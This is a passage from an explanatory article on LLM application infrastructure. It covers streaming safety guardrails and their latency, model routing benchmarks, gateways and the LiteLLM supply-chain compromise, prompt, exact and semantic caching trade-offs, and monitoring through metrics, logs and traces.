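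The rule is only useful if the scores depend on the response. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the guardrail stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe one. This suggests that it was mostly classifying the request. About 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could do well in training even if its scores depended little on how a response developed.

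To correct this, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 106,043 new responses, which paired safe and unsafe answers to the same requests, and averaged its parameters with the original's. The average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6. On those tests, the released version still blocks 14.3% of safe responses and misses 19.5% of unsafe ones. The improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar text because the new training data was based partly on the first version's errors on the same test sets, although the researchers screened out copies of the test items.

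F1 also doesn't measure whether a guardrail stops a response in time. In an earlier round of training, a copy trained further on the new data alone caught 72.6% of the harmful turns in the paired test, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model, but its F1 on the six test sets was lower (76.3 against 81.0). The researchers chose averaging for the better overall score, but note that a company more concerned with early detection might choose differently. They also recommend a short display buffer for the most serious harms, because the user can otherwise see all the harmful text produced before the guardrail stops the response.

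The guardrail reportedly takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end H100 processor when it checks 64 responses at once. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds and covers one token from every response. A single response checked alone would still take 22.2 milliseconds per token. The 0.37-millisecond figure is useful for estimating hardware costs, but the 23.7 milliseconds per step matters more for how long the user waits.

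The guardrail runs alongside the main model, so it adds no delay if the main model takes longer to produce each token than the guardrail takes to check it. If the main model produces a token every 15 milliseconds, the guardrail will be more than four seconds behind after 500 tokens. The company then has to slow the display or let users read unchecked text.

### Running the model oneself

Huyen's third trade-off is between self-hosting and using an outside provider. A company that runs its own model doesn't have to send private data elsewhere, so it needs fewer input guardrails. But it has to build the guardrails that the provider would have supplied. Self-hosting helps only with leaks to the provider, so hostile requests are still as much of a problem.

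PGuard, from November 2026, gives self-hosting another advantage. It checks responses with a small classifier that uses the intermediate values the main model already computes as it generates each token, so it doesn't need a second language model. On a model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), it reduced output speed by 0.82 to 2.26%, depending on the version and input length. In the same team's cost comparison, adding a large guard model raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone.

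Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their tokens. That figure excludes the unsafe responses it missed, so it measures speed, not coverage. The researchers also tried sending only flagged responses to a slower model for review. On one set of ordinary requests, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the responses, and the review reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. Although this review can correct false blocks, it can't catch unsafe responses that PGuard missed, because the slower model never receives them.

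PGuard needs access to the main model's internal values, which a company doesn't have when it calls an ordinary provider's API. The company can rely on the provider's own guardrails, or pay to run a separate one, such as HaloGuard 2.0, on the text the API returns.

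## Routers, gateways, caches and monitoring

A router determines where to send the requests that guardrails allow. Huyen adds routers in her third step, for applications that use more than one model. A specialised model may do better than a general one in its subject, and simple requests don't need an expensive model.

Her example is a customer support chatbot. An intent classifier predicts what the customer wants, and the router acts on the prediction:

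- A customer who wants to reset a password gets a link to the help page.
- A customer with a billing mistake goes to a human operator.
- A customer with a technical fault goes to a model finetuned for troubleshooting.

Only the technical question reaches a large model. The help page costs almost nothing to show, and its instructions are the same every time. Huyen used the chatbot example again in the June 2026 interview with SuperDataScience, adding that a company might want to build the classifier itself. This case for routing still holds with better models, because showing a link is still cheaper than generating an answer.

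If the system can take several actions, the router can also include a next-action predictor, which might choose between searching the manuals, looking up an order and asking the customer to clarify. The result of an action can change the route. In one of Huyen's examples, a 1,000-token query is routed to a model that accepts 4,000 tokens, but a web search then adds 8,000 more. The system has to cut the text or switch to a model with a larger limit. Cutting is simpler but may remove the answer.

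### What routing saves

If 60% of requests go to a model that costs a tenth as much as the main one, and all requests are about the same length, the bill falls to 46% of the original (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46).

That leaves out the cost of sending a request to the wrong model. If the original bill was $100 for 10,000 requests, routing saves $54. If bad answers lead customers to phone a human operator at $5 a call, eleven extra calls cancel the saving, which is fewer than one call for every 500 requests the cheap model handled.

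In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much money routers save without losing accuracy. They ran 13 leading models on 12,446 prompts from ten test sets and recorded each answer's score and cost. From these records, they calculated what five published routing methods would have scored and cost. They also ran the commercial router OpenRouter. The baseline was GPT-5, the single model with the best average accuracy.

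The best routers matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, or beat it by up to 4% when cost didn't matter. Others, including HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, had difficulty saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's accuracy was 24.7% below GPT-5's, but its choices may not be the only cause, because it chose from its own set of models, which the researchers couldn't change. The 31.7% saving requires a router's best setting, which a company would have to find on its own requests. Prices and models have also changed since.

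More elaborate routers may not help much. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points in accuracy. A simple method that finds similar past queries and uses the model that did best on them came within 0.4 points of the leader on every benchmark. But the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would pick a model that answers correctly whenever one exists.

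Lu and colleagues think this is because routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which one will answer a particular query correctly. Eight routers improved by only 1.24 points on average with about ten times as much training data, larger embedding models and further training of those models.

These results support the kind of routing used in Huyen's chatbot. It is much easier to tell a forgotten password from a broken printer than to predict which of two models will diagnose the printer correctly. A company could start by routing requests by type and add routing by difficulty only if its own tests show a saving.

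In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose a model for each query. After complaints, OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and restored an older model for paying users, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Those users then got the fastest and cheapest model in the series by default.

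### The gateway

A model gateway is a single layer that all of an organisation's applications use to reach its models. In its simplest form, it is a wrapper that gives every model the same interface. If a provider changes its API, the organisation updates the gateway once instead of changing every application.

Suppose the printer company has a support chatbot, a sales assistant and a tool for its programmers. Without a gateway, each needs a copy of the key that lets it use the provider's models and charges the company for them. With a gateway, only the gateway holds that key, and each application has a key to the gateway. A request from the chatbot then goes through these steps:

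1. The gateway identifies the chatbot and checks that it may use the model it has asked for.
2. It checks that the chatbot hasn't reached its spending cap.
3. It sends the request with the provider's key.
4. If the provider fails or refuses because of a rate limit, the gateway waits and tries again or falls back to another model.
5. It logs the request, the response and the cost.

In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications*, Huyen mentions a team whose API calls timed out 10% of the time. Falling back to a second provider would help that team. If the second provider failed on 1% of calls, independently of the first, only 0.1% of requests would fail at both. But a customer who waits 30 seconds for the first provider to time out may leave before the second one answers. The second model may also respond differently to a prompt written for the first, so the team has to test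 the fallback too.

A gateway is a convenient place for guardrails because every model request already passes through it. A company can update its detector for private data once, and no new application can go live without it. Rules about scope are harder to share across applications, since a question that suits the sales assistant may be off-topic for the support chatbot. The gateway has to identify which application is calling and apply that application's rules.

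*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guardrails and gateways from a third component, the firewall. It defines guardrails as constraints on what a model may do, such as filters and format checks. A gateway sits between the application and the provider and handles routing, limits, logging and caching. A firewall sits between the user and the application and coordinates the guardrails. It also keeps the conversation history, so it can detect an attack spread over several harmless-looking messages.

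In practice, the gateway and the proposed firewall differ mainly in what they can monitor. When the chatbot issues a refund, the model's output proposing it may pass through the gateway, but the application carries out the refund in the payment system. The firewall would intercept that action as well. The distinction isn't strict, since the researchers say a firewall can also run as a gateway. They work for NeuralTrust, which markets a gateway, and they propose this design without testing it.

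### One point of control, one point of failure

Huyen argues that an organisation's API keys leak easily if everyone has a copy. Keeping them in the gateway reduces that risk but makes the gateway a more valuable target. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, is an example of how serious the risk to a gateway can be.

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two LiteLLM releases that contained credential-stealing malware, according to an advisory carried by Openwall (2026). In September, Shriki (2026) reported in *Off Guard* that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or needed no key. Shriki also reported a security flaw in the gateway's guardrail feature.

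An attacker published another malicious release on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key for an internal tool that LiteLLM staff had accidentally published in May. They removed the key from public view but never revoked it. In October the attacker used it to obtain a token that gave control of all the project's code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but staff had relaxed that rule earlier in the week so they could publish fixes more often.

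Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the release was on Python's public package index for about two hours, and that people and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote in late October.

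A company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided this one. But waiting delays security fixes, including any for flaws like those Shriki found, so urgent fixes need a faster route. The company can also set spending caps with the provider, so that they still apply if someone steals the key from the gateway.

The gateway can also fail without an attack, and every application then loses access to its models. The fallback rules don't help because they run inside the gateway. A company with several applications will probably still want a gateway, with a second copy ready to take over. A company with one application and one model could reasonably follow Huyen's rule and skip it.

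### Prompt and exact caches

Caches are the fourth step. Huyen describes three kinds, which store different things and carry very different risks.

A prompt cache stores the model's processing of text that many prompts share, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions an application sends with every request). If the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and the application makes a million calls a day, the cache avoids processing about 1 billion repeated tokens a day. The model still generates a new response each time, so this cache can't give one customer another customer's answer.

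Huyen expected prompt caching to become widespread. Uber's guardrail already relies on it for the roughly 93% of its input that stays the same. Whether it saves money depends on the provider's terms. When Huyen wrote, Google gave a 75% discount on cached tokens and charged $1 per million tokens per hour to store them. With a 100,000-token printer manual and an ordinary input price of $1 per million tokens, each question costs 10 cents without the cache and 2.5 cents with it, while storage costs $2.40 a day. Ignoring the cost of processing the manual the first time, the cache breaks even at 32 questions a day.

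An exact cache stores a finished result and returns it when the same request is made again. If a customer asks for a summary of the A300, the system writes one, saves it and gives it to the next customer who asks. The cache can also save the results of slow steps such as database queries and web searches. Its space is limited, so it needs a rule for what to delete, such as the result that has gone unused the longest.

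Huyen advises against caching a question like "What's the status of my recent order?" because other users are unlikely to reuse it. Privacy is a stronger reason, since many customers may type exactly those words, and a cache that compares only the words would show one customer another's order. The system should either keep such answers out of the cache or store them separately for each customer. It also has to delete a cached product summary, such as the A300's, when the specifications change, or customers will keep getting the old one.

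### Semantic caches

A semantic cache also returns stored answers, but the new question only has to be similar to an old one. In Huyen's example, someone asks "What's the capital of Vietnam?" and the system saves the answer, "Hanoi". Another user then asks "What's the capital city of Vietnam?" The system turns the new question into an embedding, finds the closest stored question and compares their similarity with a threshold. If the similarity is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.90, the user gets "Hanoi" without a call to the main model.

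Now someone asks "What's the largest city of Vietnam?" If this question's similarity to the stored one is 0.93, the system returns "Hanoi" again, although the correct answer is Ho Chi Minh City. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent this mistake, but it would also reject some real paraphrases.

In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) measured this trade-off on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. They started with an empty cache and fed in the requests one at a time. The table gives each figure as a share of all requests.

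| Similarity threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: answered wrongly from cache | Search: answered from cache | Search: answered wrongly from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

At the loosest threshold, 40% of the cached search answers were labelled wrong. The true error rates are lower, because human reviewers found many mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Between 0.97 and 0.99, about 80% of the matches labelled wrong were usable. The chat figures also overstate how useful the cache would usually be, because the chat collection contains many deliberate paraphrases.

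*TweakLLM* (2025) reports an earlier test that supports this, using pairs of similar questions from Quora. About 10% of cached answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. A stricter threshold cut errors to 3%, but the cache then answered only about a fifth of the questions it could have.

For a support chatbot, the most relevant data are tweets to Amazon's support account. Xin and Abouelseoud looked at 6,231 borderline matches, with similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, and found that only 1.0 to 1.5% could share an answer. They checked whether Amazon had sent nearly the same reply to both customers, which may miss some interchangeable answers. Questions with similar embeddings can need different answers. A customer who asks "How do I pause my subscription?" and gets the answer to "How do I cancel my subscription?" may lose the subscription.

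A second model can check whether the cached answer fits before the user sees it. An off-the-shelf checker helped slightly with the chat prompts but made results worse on the search queries. A checker trained on each collection's own matches beat a simple threshold at all 18 settings tested across three collections. But the same training made the checker less accurate on tweets to Comcast's support account, where the share of reusable matches had risen from 1.0% to 5.2% after the training period. Xin has a commercial version of such a checker, which is a reason to give the failures more weight than the successes.

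In 2024 Huyen called the value of semantic caching "more dubious" than that of other caches, but thought it might be worthwhile if enough questions matched. In January 2025 she listed "Use semantic caching" under the pitfall of starting too complex. It is the only one of the four examples listed without a condition, such as the "when prompting works" attached to finetuning. The later measurements back her doubts, at least for customer support. An exact cache for common questions and a prompt cache for shared text give much of the saving without semantic caching's wrong matches.

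### Following a failed request

Huyen divides monitoring into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers about the whole system, logs are records of individual events, and a trace follows one request through every step.

Suppose customers start getting the wrong print speed for the A300. The problem first shows up in a metric, when the share of customers who ask for a human operator after a technical question rises from 4% to 9%. The team breaks the figure down by release and finds that the rise began with Tuesday's. It then searches the logs for affected conversations and opens the trace of one.

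| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | 20 ms | Allowed |
| Router | 15 ms | Sent to the troubleshooting model |
| Retrieval | 90 ms | Found the specifications for the A200 |
| Model | 1,900 ms | Gave the A200's print speed |
| Output guardrail | 25 ms | Allowed |

The fault is in retrieval, which fetched the wrong document. The model based its answer on that document, and the output guardrail passed the answer because it agreed with the retrieved text. Without the trace, the team might have spent days rewriting the prompt.

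Huyen's rule for logs is to "log everything", including the system's settings, the query, the final output and any intermediate outputs. This makes faults much easier to find, but it can weaken the privacy protection that the input guardrail provides. If the guardrail hides a customer's phone number from the provider but the log stores the original message, the number is now in another database. The company should mask the logs too, or limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

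### Which guardrail figures to track

The block rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is ambiguous. If it rises from 3% to 6% overnight, the company may be under attack, or a new rule may be blocking honest customers. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend logging every decision to allow, block, mask or cut off a response, along with the policy that caused it and the reason. The team can then see which rule produced the rise and read a sample of the blocked requests to estimate how many were blocked by mistake.

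False passes are harder to count because nothing marks them in the log. The team can read customer complaints and regularly run tests that send known attacks to the guardrail to see how many get through. It should rerun them after every change to the model, prompt or rules.

The team also needs to know how much delay the guardrails add. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues measure the time within which 95% of requests get a response (the 95th percentile), with and without guardrails. If that is 900 milliseconds without guardrails and 980 with them, the added delay is 80 milliseconds. An average could hide a guardrail that is usually fast but occasionally very slow.

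But they stop timing when the model begins its response, so this figure misses any delay during streaming. A guardrail that falls four seconds behind a long response would still look fast. For streamed responses, the team should also track how far the guardrail is behind the text on the screen.

The last figure is how often the guardrail crashes or times out. When it does, the system has to either let the request through unchecked or refuse it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues advise applying stricter rules or human review and alerting the operators. A support chatbot could reasonably let a question about print speeds through, but a refund should wait until the guardrail is working again.
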